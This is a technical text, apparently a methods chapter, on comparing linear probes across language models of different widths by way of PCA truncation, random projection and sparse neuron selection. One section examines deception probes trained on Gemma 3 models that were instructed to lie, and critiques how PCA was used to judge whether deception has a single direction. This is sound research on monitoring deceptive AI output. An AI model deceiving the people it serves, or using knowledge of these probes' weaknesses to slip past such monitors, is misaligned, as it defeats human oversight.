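The trend is small and rests on few families. If each family were equally likely to be positive or negative, all five would be positive once in 32 times, and this is the strongest result the test can give with five families. One family, I-JEPA, has only two sizes, with 630 million and 1 billion parameters. Without it, $T$ falls to 0.00537 at full width and 0.00673 at 256 components, so this pair of models contributes about 40% of the total in both cases. The reverse translation, from Hyper Suprime-Cam to Legacy, gave a full-width $T$ of 0.00447, with one family negative. Leaving out I-JEPA reduced that to 0.00103. Hoy and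 colleagues accordingly limit their main claim to the Legacy-to-Hyper Suprime-Cam direction.

Truncation also raised the translated scores themselves:

| Components | Average score after translation |
|---|---|
| 128 | 0.044 |
| 256 | 0.050 |
| 512 | 0.055 |
| Full embedding | 0.042 |

Quaremba and colleagues found the opposite with their text detectors, which mostly scored slightly higher without PCA. Overfitting is one likely explanation for the difference, because at full width the regression must estimate many weights for directions with very little variance. Truncation also simplified the regression's target, since it shortened the embeddings of both surveys. Without translation, reducing the embeddings to 256 components hardly changed the score, which was about 0.024 when the researchers fitted one PCA to both surveys.

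If overfitting hurt the widest models most, their width would have hidden part of the size trend rather than created it. $T$ is slightly higher at 256 components, which fits this explanation, but the uncertainty is too large to confirm it.

Hoy and colleagues also reduced the Legacy embeddings from all sixteen models to 256 components each and fitted translations in both directions for the 101 pairs of models from different families. Translation increased the overlap for every pair, by an average of 0.059 from the larger model to the smaller and 0.062 from the smaller to the larger. With the same number of components, the larger model's embedding had no advantage in predicting the smaller model's.

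### Quadratic probes with 2,145 parameters

Width matters even more for a quadratic probe, which is a linear probe that also receives the square of every input and the product of every pair. With $d$ inputs it has $d$ weights for the inputs themselves, $d$ for the squares, $d(d-1)/2$ for the products of different inputs, and one constant. The total is

$$\frac{d(d+1)}{2} + d + 1$$

Doubling the width nearly quadruples the number of parameters. With 64 inputs, there are $2{,}080 + 64 + 1 = 2{,}145$ parameters.

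Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, trained such probes on three Pythia models to tell singular words from plural ones in an annotated English corpus. The full quadratic probe has 131,841 parameters at width 512, and training it took 44 minutes. At width 768 it has 296,065 and at width 1,024 it has 525,825, and neither was feasible on their computing budget. They therefore also trained quadratic probes on 64 principal components, which have 2,145 parameters in every model. The scores are balanced accuracies, meaning the average of the accuracy on singular words and the accuracy on plural words:

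| Model | Width | Linear probe, full width | Quadratic probe, full width | Quadratic probe, 64 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 0.919 | 0.917 | 0.900 |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 0.926 | not feasible | 0.912 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 0.929 | not feasible | 0.855 |

The full-width linear probe does slightly better on larger models, but the largest model comes last when all three probes have 2,145 parameters. The full-width probe recovers number from the 410M model with a balanced accuracy of 0.929, so it would be wrong to conclude from the last column alone that this model represents number less well than the 70M model.

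A quadratic probe on 64 components can reproduce any linear probe on the same components by giving the squares and products zero weight. It still scores 7.4 points below the full linear probe in the 410M model, compared with 1.9 and 1.4 points in the two smaller ones. PCA may have dropped more of the information about number in the largest model. Or the probe may have been poorly fitted, because Lee and Kondor used the same ridge penalty throughout and centred the activations without standardising them. Squares and products exaggerate differences in scale, so a penalty that suits one model may suit another badly. A linear probe on the same 64 components would help distinguish these explanations. If it also scored far below the full linear probe in the 410M model, truncation would be the likely cause.

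In the same paper, Lee and Kondor use a simulation with a known right answer to show that truncation can mislead badly. They embedded the same eight-dimensional signal in two artificial representations, of widths 64 and 128. They trained probes on the narrower one, learned a linear translation from paired examples, and applied the probes to the wider one. With eight principal components from each representation, the transferred probes reached a balanced accuracy of 0.996.

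They then added 56 dimensions of unrelated variation to each representation. Accuracy with eight components fell to 0.573, close to chance, because most of the leading components now described the unrelated variation. A translation between the full representations still gave 0.990, so the signal was intact in both. Eight was in a sense the ideal number of components, since it matched the true dimension of the signal.

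### Deception probes and the first principal component

Components can also mislead when researchers use them to count how many directions a model uses for a property. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, does this for deception in Google's Gemma 3 models. The main dataset consists of 1,000 factual questions, each of which the model answers twice, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to give a false answer. The probes read the residual stream at the last token of the answer, and 60% of the 2,000 answers serve as training data. These are the AUROC scores at the layer that worked best for each model:

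| Model | Width | 1 component | 5 components | 50 components | Full width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | 0.609 | 0.908 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 0.661 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3,840 | 0.804 | 0.938 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 0.672 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Cover's formula implies that the full-width probes could separate almost any labelling of the 1,200 training answers, while a probe on 50 components could not. Probes on 50 components still reach an AUROC of at least 0.994 on held-out answers, so the high scores don't depend on having thousands of inputs.

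The table shows little about the effect of model size. At full width, all four models score within 0.002 of each other and at the ceiling, so there is no size trend for truncation to explain. With fewer components, the best model depends on how many are kept. The 12B model scores highest with one component, the 4B model with three and the 27B model with five. Since the full-width probe separates the classes almost perfectly in every model, these changes reflect how high the useful directions rank by variance in each one.

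Kumar argues that the weak scores from one principal component decisively reject the hypothesis that a single linear direction encodes deception. But Kumar defines that hypothesis as a logistic regression on the activations with a single weight vector, which is the form of the full-width linear probe. That probe uses one direction, and its AUROC is at least 0.998 in every model. The one-component result shows only that the first principal component is a different direction. Kumar comes close to this conclusion in an appendix, describing the probe's weight vector as not aligned with a single dominant direction.

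The probe on 50 components also uses a single direction, since its weights map back to one vector in the full space. The number of components therefore does not indicate how many separate directions the model uses.

Scores should climb as components are added even if one direction is all a probe needs. In the Gaussian model used earlier for low-variance directions, with class gaps $\Delta_i$ and within-class spreads $\sigma_i$, the best linear probe on the first $m$ components has an AUROC of

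$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\Delta_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}\right)$$

In this model, a single direction with weights proportional to $\Delta_i/\sigma_i^2$ is optimal by construction, but its AUROC still rises with every component along which the classes differ. For the 4B model, an AUROC of 0.661 on one component and 0.998 at full width would mean that the first component supplies only about 2% of the sum. We would therefore expect to see the pattern in the table if one useful direction were spread over many components.

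Comparing the full linear probe with a nonlinear one is a better test of whether one direction is enough. Kumar trained a small neural network with 256 hidden units on the same activations. It scored between 0.998 and 1.000, essentially the same as the linear probe, so one direction is enough for this dataset. The model may still contain other directions that carry the same information, which these scores don't measure.

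Gurnee and Tegmark had already found a weak first component and interpreted it differently. In their data, the first several components separated kinds of entity, such as cities from natural landmarks, and they said this was why a location probe needs more than a few components.

Kumar also uses PCA to argue that the probes combine many weak features and that there is no coherent deception subspace. For each question, the paper subtracts the activations for one answer from those for the other. It then applies PCA to the differences and compares the eigenvalues with those from 1,000 copies of the data with randomly flipped signs. No component's eigenvalue exceeded the 95th percentile of the flipped copies in any model.

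This test could hardly have given another result. If $v_i$ is the difference vector for question $i$ and $\bar v$ is the mean of the $n$ difference vectors, PCA finds the eigenvectors of

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i v_i^\top - \bar v\,\bar v^\top$$

Flipping the sign of a whole vector, the usual procedure for paired data, leaves $v_i v_i^\top$ unchanged, so the flips affect only the mean. A deception direction common to all the questions would appear in $\bar v$, which PCA subtracts from the real data. In the flipped copies the mean is close to zero, so the same direction remains and adds to the variance. The real eigenvalues will therefore tend to be no larger than the flipped ones, however strong the common direction is. The paper's eight ratios of the first real eigenvalue to the 95th percentile of the flipped ones range from 0.798 to 1.000.

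The paper's strongest evidence against a universal deception direction is that probes trained on the factual questions transferred poorly to two other datasets, a result that doesn't involve PCA. Their AUROC was only 0.443 to 0.572 on a role-play dataset. On a dataset where the model contradicts its own apparent beliefs, the 27B model's probe had an AUROC of 0.147, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

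But the probe may not be detecting deception even on the factual questions. Between 29% and 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers contained the correct answer, because the model had failed to lie. In the 4B model, the probe's AUROC was 0.998 for answers that avoided the truth and 0.999 for those that did not. Kumar acknowledges that the probe seems to detect the instruction to deceive. Such a probe could fail on other datasets even if deception itself had a common direction.

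The paper has one comparison that leaves room for a size trend. Kumar told the models to answer in eight unusual styles, such as that of a pirate or a small child, and applied the original probes without retraining. The average AUROC was 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for 4B, 0.609 for 12B and 0.485 for 27B. These probes used the full width, so the poor result for the largest model could partly reflect its 5,376 inputs. Repeating the test with 50 components per model would have helped check this.

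The choice of layer seems to matter more than width here, though. In a later experiment on the same styles, Kumar probed the 27B model at layer 34 instead of layer 27, and the ordinary probe averaged about 0.92. That is 43 points higher than at layer 27, while the largest gap between models in the original test was 27 points.

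## Random projection to a shared size

Random projection gives the probe $m$ random weighted sums of the $d$ activation values. Unlike PCA truncation, it does not rank directions by variance. Projecting a wide layer usually weakens the differences between classes, and the effect is often stronger in wider layers.

### Drawing and using the matrix

For each model, the researcher draws a $d \times m$ matrix $R$ and replaces every activation vector $x$ with

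$$z = R^\top x$$

The entries of $R$ are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of $1/m$. Three kinds of matrix are common:

| Type | Entries |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | normally distributed with variance $1/m$ |
| Random sign | $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$, equally likely |
| Sparse | 0 with probability $1-q$, otherwise $\pm 1/\sqrt{mq}$ |

This scaling preserves squared lengths on average. Each of the $m$ sums has an expected square of $\lVert x \rVert^2/m$, and these expected squares add up to $\lVert x \rVert^2$. Random signs take less memory than Gaussian entries, and sparse matrices also save computation because each sum leaves out most activation values.

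The researcher fixes $R$ before training and uses it for both the training and the test data. Because $R$ is drawn without looking at the data, it can't leak information about the test set, and it doesn't need to be refit in every cross-validation fold, as PCA does. But trying many random seeds and keeping the one with the best score would make the choice of projection depend on the labels. It is safer to choose several seeds in advance, train a probe on each projection, and report the average score and its spread.

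In *LOCKR*, Zhao, Yu and Zhao (2026) wanted to detect when a diffusion language model, which writes by repeatedly revising a draft, had settled early on a wrong answer. They studied two model families, DiffusionGemma and LLaDA-2, whose hidden states have different widths. To use the same detector architecture on both, they projected every hidden vector to 128 dimensions using matrices of random signs, with a separate matrix for each layer and a seed fixed before training.

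Each vector was projected to a shared size of 128, but the detector received 256 of these vectors for each answer, or 32,768 numbers in all. The vectors came from four moments, four layers and two selections of eight token positions. The five datasets contain between 26,752 and 50,128 examples. By Cover's formula, a linear classifier with 32,768 inputs could almost certainly fit random labels for any of these datasets, although Zhao and colleagues filled some positions with zeros, which somewhat reduces its capacity. The formula doesn't apply directly to their detector, a recurrent network that reads the vectors in sequence. For an ordinary probe, however, the number to match is the total number of inputs rather than the size of each projected vector.

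As with PCA, the researcher can express a trained probe in the original activation space. The weights become $w_x = R\,w_z$ and the constant stays the same. The ridge penalty does not carry over so neatly, because the columns of $R$ are not orthonormal. On average over draws,

$$\lVert R\,w_z \rVert^2 = \frac{d}{m}\,\lVert w_z \rVert^2$$

If both probes use the same $\lambda$ and $m$, the penalty on a given length of $w_x$ is eight times weaker at width 4,096 than at width 512. Standardising the projected inputs on the training set, as Zhao and colleagues did, removes most of this difference. Tuning $\lambda$ separately for each model also helps.

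### Shared size without shared coordinates

As with PCA, models of different width need separate projection matrices, so the first input to one model's probe is unrelated to the first input to another's.

A probe trained on one model therefore does not transfer to the other. Suppose the weights $w$ work well on model 1 after projection with $R_1$, where they correspond to the direction $R_1 w$ in the model's activation space. Applying the same $w$ to model 2 means using the direction $R_2 w$, which is random with respect to anything model 2 represents. Over many draws of $R_2$, accuracy on two equally common classes would average 50%. Reusing one matrix for two models of equal width would not help either, because nothing in separate training makes the two networks' coordinates match.

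To move a probe between models, a researcher needs a map from one activation space to the other, and the map has to respect the direction that the probe uses. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, write this condition for a source model $S$ and a target model $T$ as

$$x_T \approx A\,x_S, \qquad A^\top v_T \approx c\,v_S$$

where $v_S$ and $v_T$ are the directions for the same distinction in the two models and $c$ is a constant. It follows that

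$$v_T^\top x_T \approx (A^\top v_T)^\top x_S \approx c\,v_S^\top x_S$$

so the two models' scores are proportional.

Chlenski and colleagues tested how closely real models come to this on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They scored each model by the log-odds it gives to one answer over the other, which is a linear function of its final representation. Among five open models, the squared correlation between two models' log-odds ranged from 0.174 to 0.795, with a median of 0.650. Some of that agreement came from both models getting the answer right. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, the squared correlation was 0.66 over all questions, but only 0.42 and 0.35 when questions whose correct answer was "yes" and those whose correct answer was "no" were analyzed separately. A low value rules out an accurate map of this kind for the yes/no distinction, so we can't assume that one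 exists. Lee and Kondor's translated probes worked well in simulation, but the simulation was built so that both representations contained the same signal.

### The Johnson-Lindenstrauss bound

The usual justification for random projection is a lemma that William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984. It says that any $n$ points can be mapped to a fairly small number of dimensions while nearly preserving all the distances between them. Sanjoy Dasgupta and Anupam Gupta later gave a short proof with an explicit bound. For a permitted distortion $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, it is enough that

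$$m \ge \frac{4\ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2 - \varepsilon^3/3}$$

Some linear map then satisfies, for every pair of points $x$ and $y$,

$$(1-\varepsilon)\lVert x-y\rVert^2 \le \lVert R^\top x - R^\top y\rVert^2 \le (1+\varepsilon)\lVert x-y\rVert^2$$

The proof starts with a single pair. A random projection distorts its squared distance by more than $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at most

$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{m}{2}\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon^3}{3}\right)\right)$$

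When $m$ meets the bound, the chance that a given pair fails is at most $2/n^2$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the chance that at least one fails is at most $1-1/n$. A random matrix therefore works with probability at least $1/n$, so a suitable matrix exists.

For 2,000 examples the bound gives these sizes:

| Permitted distortion of squared distances | Dimensions required |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 6,500 |
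| 20% | about 1,750 |
| 50% | about 365 |
| 100% | about 183 |

Studies often project to 64 or 128 dimensions, which is too few for the guarantee to apply at all. Even a distortion of 100%, which would let two different points land in the same place, requires 183 dimensions. The formula allows only 14 points in 64 dimensions.

The guarantee is also only that a single draw succeeds with a probability of at least 1 in 2,000. By the same argument, a researcher would need about 2,285 dimensions to be 99% sure that a single draw keeps distortion within 20%. Neither 1,750 nor 2,285 dimensions is possible as a shared size if one of the models is only 512 wide.

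However, the bound is conservative because it covers all 1,999,000 pairs at once. With Gaussian entries, the squared distance of a typical pair changes by about 18% at $m = 64$ and about 12% at $m = 128$. A projection that doesn't meet the bound may still preserve most distances fairly well.

The lemma fits better when a study compares distances and projects to thousands of dimensions. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, measured whether image-recognition networks and the brain agree on which images are similar. To save memory, they used a sparse matrix to project any layer with more than 4,096 values to 4,096, and left narrower layers alone. They selected the best layer for comparison with human brain scans using up to 1,000 images per person. For 1,000 images and 4,096 dimensions, the bound allows a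 distortion of about 12%, though it applies only loosely because they measured distances by correlation. They used the projection only to choose a layer and computed the final similarity scores at full width.

They also fitted ridge regressions to predict the brain responses, and these did use the projected values throughout. The first layer of their main network has 290,400 values, and each projected input sums about 540 of them.

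A cap of 4,096 does not always make layers equally wide, because a layer of 768 values would stay at 768. It does in Mehta and Bonner's main network, because all five convolutional layers exceed the cap and both fully connected layers have exactly 4,096 units. The networks they compared in this analysis also shared one architecture and differed in how many classes they had learned to distinguish, so width could not explain differences between them, with or without the projection.

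A linear classifier can work well even if the projection distorts some distances. In *Compressed Fisher Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2010), Robert Durrant and Ata Kabán bounded the average error of a linear discriminant on randomly projected data. They found that the number of dimensions required for good performance grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, whereas in the Johnson-Lindenstrauss bound it grows with the logarithm of the number of examples.

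Preserving distances also doesn't guarantee that a probe will keep its accuracy. The lemma doesn't depend on the original width $d$, so a projection preserves distances equally well from 512 dimensions and from 4,096. But its effect on a probe can depend heavily on $d$.

### Why the wider layer can lose more

Take the earlier Gaussian model of two equally common classes, but with noise of the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. If the class means differ by a vector $\delta$, the accuracy of the best linear probe on the full layer simplifies to

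$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{2\sigma}\right)$$

On average, the projection preserves the squared length of the gap between the classes ($\delta$) and that of the noise, which is about $d\sigma^2$. But the noise is now spread over $m$ directions instead of $d$, so its variance in each direction, including along the gap, rises from $\sigma^2$ to about $\sigma^2 d/m$.

We can make this exact by looking at the original space. A probe on the projected inputs can only use directions in the $m$-dimensional subspace spanned by the columns of $R$. The noise is equally strong in all of them, so the only thing that matters is how much of $\delta$ lies in the subspace. With Gaussian entries, the subspace has no preferred orientation. If we divide the squared length of $\delta$ among $d$ randomly oriented perpendicular axes, each axis gets a share of $1/d$ on average, and the subspace contains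 $m$ of them. If $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the subspace, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert P\delta\rVert^2 = \frac{m}{d}\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

The accuracy after projection is therefore about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{2\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{m}{d}}\right)$$

Now suppose a 512-wide model and a 4,096-wide model both allow a probe to reach 97.7% at full width, which means that $\lVert\delta\rVert/2\sigma = 2$. These are the best accuracies after projection:

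| Shared dimension | Model of width 512 (%) | Model of width 4,096 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 76.0 | 59.9 |
| 128 | 84.1 | 63.8 |
| 256 | 92.1 | 69.1 |
| 512 | 97.7 | 76.0 |

At 256 dimensions, the narrower model's accuracy is 23 points higher, although the two models separate the classes equally well. To match its 92.1%, the wider model would have to make fewer than one error in 100 million examples at full width.

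Repeating the projection would not reveal the problem. At $m = 256$, each model's accuracy typically varies by less than one percentage point between draws. A researcher who averaged over ten seeds would see a large, stable gap between the models and might take it for a real difference.

PCA truncation would do much better here. The variance along $\delta$ is $5\sigma^2$, compared with $\sigma^2$ in every other direction, so with enough data the first principal component alone would preserve the full 97.7%.

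Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) also used random projection as a control for probes in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. They trained linear probes on five language models to recover facts that matter when people assign blame, such as whether someone acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent the harm. In all five models, the full-width probes generally scored higher than probes on a 64-dimensional random projection.

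Some full-width probes came close to 90% balanced accuracy, including in Qwen3-8B, which is 4,096 wide. If the noise were equal in every direction, a probe with 90% accuracy at that width would fall to about 56% on 64 projected inputs. The higher full-width scores therefore don't show whether the original probes benefited from an artefact of width.

A random projection retains some of the information about the label, so the projected probe is not a chance baseline either. Yu and colleagues used a separate control with shuffled training labels as the chance baseline, and it stayed near 50%.

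Their comparison gives some evidence about overfitting. They trained separate probes for each language, type of story and kind of judgement. The English set of real-life stories with questions about responsibility has 720 questions, which leaves at most 648 for training in each fold. A probe with 4,096 inputs can fit any labelling of 648 examples, while a probe with 64 inputs has about ten examples per input. The full-width probes still did better in most cases, so overfitting seems to have hurt them less than the projection hurt the smaller probes. Quaremba and colleagues' results with and without PCA suggested the same.

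### Activations that use few dimensions

Real activations are unlikely to have equal noise in thousands of directions. At the other extreme, if they lie in a subspace of $r$ dimensions, with $r \le m$, almost every random projection preserves linear separability.

To see why, let the columns of a $d \times r$ matrix $B$ span the subspace, so that every activation vector is $x = Bc$ for some $c$. Suppose a probe with weights $w$ separates the classes at full width. We need weights $u$ for the projected inputs that give the same scores, which means that

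$$u^\top R^\top B c = w^\top B c \quad \text{for every } c$$

This holds if $B^\top R\,u = B^\top w$, a system of $r$ equations in $m$ unknowns. If $R$ has Gaussian entries and $m \ge r$, the equations are independent with probability 1, so a solution exists. For example, if a layer of width 4,096 has activations that span 600 dimensions, projecting them to 600 or more dimensions would lose no separability.

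When $m$ is close to $r$, the solution may need large weights, which a ridge penalty discourages. A penalised probe can therefore lose some accuracy even though the projection keeps all the information. A shared dimension well above $r$ reduces this problem.

Accuracy can fall sharply once $m$ drops below $r$. In the earlier example, ten of the eleven directions contain only noise with a variance of 100, and the eleventh separates the classes with 97.7% accuracy. A random projection to eleven dimensions preserves that accuracy. With ten dimensions, accuracy varies by draw, with a median of about 67% and half of all draws between about 60% and 81%.

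Random projection keeps signal from the useful direction, which PCA truncation to ten components dropped, but it mixes strong noise into each of the probe's inputs. To cancel the ten noisy directions, the probe's ten weights would have to satisfy ten equations, and in general the only solution is to set every weight to zero, which also removes the signal. Training therefore has to trade off removing noise against keeping the signal.

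In general, each strong source of irrelevant variation uses up about one of the $m$ dimensions. The loss is small when a layer has one extreme coordinate and the projection has 64 outputs, because the probe's weights can cancel that coordinate and still have 63 dimensions of freedom. The loss becomes serious when the number of strong irrelevant directions approaches $m$. Random projection therefore only partly fixes PCA's dependence on variance, because high-variance directions can still obscure the one the probe needs.

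An older experiment suggests that some representations are far from the equal-noise case. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) studied BERT and RoBERTa models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They took the final vector each model passes to its classifier, kept only its components along a few random directions, and ran the classifier on the result.

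With as few as three random directions, accuracy could match that of the full vector or fall far below it. The vectors in the RoBERTa models tested have 1,024 values, so if noise were equal in every direction, three random directions would preserve only about 0.3% of the squared separation between classes. That would make it practically impossible to match the original accuracy of a model that did well to begin with. The matches probably occurred because training had left these final vectors varying mostly along a few directions related to the decision. But one of the two models had an original accuracy of only 57%, so matching it means less than matching the other model's 80%.

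The same study found that deleting a few random directions had no effect on accuracy. We would expect this under either assumption about the noise, because removing 10 of 1,024 directions at random leaves about 99% of the squared separation. This kind of test therefore can't show which assumption is correct.

Rozanova and colleagues conclude that a single random baseline can mislead, and recommend comparing several random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. They used each model's existing classifier, which could not adapt to the directions that remained. A new probe trained on each projection can adapt, so its scores should vary less between draws. They can still vary by 20 points or more, as the example with eleven directions shows.

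## Sparse probes restricted to k neurons

A $k$-sparse probe takes a small number $k$ of individual neurons as inputs, whereas random projection mixes all of a layer's neurons into each input. Probes with the same $k$ have the same number of inputs however wide their layers are, and the researcher also learns which neurons carry the signal. But the researcher has to choose the $k$ neurons, and a wider layer has more candidates.

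### The search for the best subset

A $k$-sparse probe is a linear probe with at most $k$ non-zero weights. For $n$ examples with activations $x_i$ and labels $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, the best one solves

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(y_i,\, w^\top x_i + b) + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w\rVert_0 \le k$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example, $\lVert w\rVert_0$ counts the non-zero weights, and $1/\gamma$ is the strength of the ridge penalty.

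If we already know which neurons to use, this is an ordinary ridge-penalised probe, which a computer fits quickly. Choosing the neurons is hard because there are $\binom{d}{k}$ possible sets. A layer of 2,048 neurons contains about $3\times10^{14}$ sets of five, and a layer of 16,384 contains about $10^{19}$. At one microsecond per set, trying them all would take more than nine years for the first layer and about 310,000 years for the second. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017), in *Sparse Classification*, note that most researchers have therefore settled for approximations.

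### Scoring neurons one at a time

The simplest approximation gives each neuron a score and keeps the $k$ neurons with the highest scores. One common score is the difference between the class means. If $\bar{x}_j^{+}$ is the mean activation of neuron $j$ over the positive examples and $\bar{x}_j^{-}$ its mean over the negative ones, the score is

$$s_j = \left|\,\bar{x}_j^{+} - \bar{x}_j^{-}\,\right|$$

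Ranking neurons by the difference between their class means takes a fraction of a second, but it favours neurons with large activations. A neuron that rises from 0 to 0.1 whenever the property is present would separate the classes perfectly and still rank below a noisy neuron whose means differ by 1. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes a partial remedy, dividing each unit's activations by its mean non-zero activation before comparing the classes. Another option is the F-statistic, which divides the variation between the classes by the variation within them.

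Mutual information measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. Unlike the mean difference, it can detect a neuron that takes middling values on positive examples and extreme values on negative ones. But a linear probe can't use such a neuron by itself, so a high score doesn't guarantee a useful input.

All of these scores are computed one neuron at a time, so they can miss neurons that are useful only in combination. Suppose neuron A is the label ($+1$ or $-1$) plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. Neuron B is the same noise without the label, plus a small error of its own with a standard deviation of 0.5. A probe on A alone classifies about 63% of examples correctly. Neuron B is useless by itself, and its class means are equal, so none of these scores would select it. But a probe that subtracts B from A cancels most of the noise and reaches about 98%.

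### Choosing neurons jointly

Training a probe on all the neurons at once can reveal that B is useful. The researcher replaces the ridge penalty with an $L_1$ penalty, $\lambda\sum_j |w_j|$, to push most of the probe's weights to zero, then ranks the neurons by the size of their weights.

Bertsimas and colleagues found that this method, also called the lasso, tends to keep too many inputs. They used the activity of 14,858 genes to distinguish two types of lung cancer in 1,145 patients. The $L_1$-penalised classifier kept 171 genes and had an AUROC of 0.987, while an exact sparse classifier kept 50 and had 0.982. In simulations where 30 of 1,000 inputs determined the label, the lasso kept including irrelevant inputs even with plenty of data. But when the researchers set both methods to select exactly 30 inputs, both converged on the right ones, though the exact method needed somewhat fewer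 examples. The lasso's weakness therefore matters less for probing, where the researcher usually fixes $k$.

Gurnee and colleagues propose adaptive thresholding to cover a large range of $k$:

1. Train a logistic regression on a large set of neurons, with both $L_1$ and ridge penalties.
2. Keep the neurons with the largest absolute weights, up to the next value of $k$ in a decreasing schedule.
3. Retrain on those neurons alone, so that the weights adjust to the loss of the others.
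4. Repeat until $k$ reaches 1.

The retraining matters when neurons carry similar information. Three nearly identical neurons may split the weight in a large probe, so each looks unimportant, but once two are removed, retraining shifts their weight to the third. The method is still greedy, because it never restores a neuron it has removed.

Their other proposal, optimal sparse probing, uses the algorithm from *Sparse Classification* to look for a subset that is provably the best. Let $s$ be a vector with a 1 for each neuron in the subset and a 0 for each of the others, and let $c(s)$ be the lowest penalised loss that a probe on that subset can reach. Bertsimas and colleagues show that $c(s)$ is the maximum of a family of functions that are linear in $s$. It is therefore convex, and any plane tangent to it lies on or below it everywhere. The algorithm uses those planes as follows:

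1. Start with a plausible subset, such as one from the lasso.
2. Fit the ridge-penalised probe on that subset. The fit gives $c(s)$ and its slope for every neuron in the layer, including those outside the subset.
3. Use the loss and the slopes to construct a tangent plane. No subset can have a loss below it.
4. Find the subset for which the planes so far allow the lowest loss. That value is a lower bound on the loss of every subset.
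5. Return to step 2 with the new subset, and stop when the lower bound meets the loss of the best subset found.

The slope for neuron $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial s_j} = -\frac{\gamma}{2}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i x_{ij}\right)^2$$

where $\alpha_i$ is largest in size for examples that the current probe classifies badly. A steep slope means that the neuron could correct many of the remaining errors. This is how the algorithm can discover that B would help a probe that already uses A.

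In Bertsimas and colleagues' simulations, the algorithm finished within seconds when there were many examples but hit a three-minute limit when there were few. It usually found the best subset early and spent most of its time proving that no other subset was better. *Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models* (2022) speeds up such searches by using cutting planes to tell when a feature isn't worth exploring further.

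Whatever the selection method, Gurnee and colleagues then trained a new logistic regression on only the chosen neurons. Refitting removes the shrinkage that selection imposed on the weights, but not the effect of that shrinkage on which neurons were chosen. They gave the two classes equal total weight and tuned the settings on a small sample of models and properties before using them everywhere. A shared penalty can distort comparisons between full-width probes, but it should matter much less when a probe has a few inputs and thousands of examples.

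### How the selection methods compare

Gurnee and colleagues compared five selection methods and a random choice of neurons for $k$ from 1 to 8. The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of positive examples that it finds). They measured F1 on held-out data and averaged it over models and properties, taking the best layer for each combination:

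| Method | 1 neuron | 2 neurons | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | Run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Class-mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| $L_1$ weights | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

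The simplest score does as well as any other when the probe uses one neuron. $L_1$ weights do worst of the five methods with the fewest neurons and best with the most, as we would expect if judging neurons jointly matters more when there are more of them. Optimal sparse probing does best with two to five neurons, but by at most half a point, and it takes about 180 times as long as the mean difference. The comparison doesn't include adaptive thresholding, which Gurnee and colleagues used to study how sparsity changes with model size.

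The methods may differ more than these figures suggest. To save time, Gurnee and colleagues first filtered every layer down to the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences, and for optimal sparse probing they kept only the top 50. A neuron like B would probably not have been in the top 50, so the optimal method could not have found it. The first filter also kept half of each layer in the smallest Pythia model but only a sixteenth in the largest.

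### Good rankings and good classifiers

A sparse probe can score well because the researcher chose informative neurons, or because the classifier makes good use of less informative ones. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) showed how easily these two explanations are confused.

They probed multilingual BERT for grammatical attributes such as number and gender in nine languages and at three layers, for 156 combinations in total. They ranked the 768 coordinates of each word's representation by the weights of a linear classifier, by a greedy search with a classifier that assumes Gaussian inputs, and by the difference between class means. They then trained both classifiers on the top $k$ coordinates of each ranking, and also tried random and reversed rankings.

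In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat a random order, which in turn beat every reversed ranking. In the others, one classifier could score higher with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking. Comparing the two selection methods by the accuracy of their own classifiers would have led to the wrong conclusion about which one found better neurons.

Antverg and Belinkov gave each word a random label and tested whether the linear and Gaussian classifiers could learn those labels. The Gaussian classifier learned them better once it had enough coordinates as input, so some of its accuracy on the real task probably came from memorising individual words. On other attributes, it failed because the coordinates were far from Gaussian. Yet with few coordinates, even the linear classifier did better with the Gaussian method's ranking than with its own.

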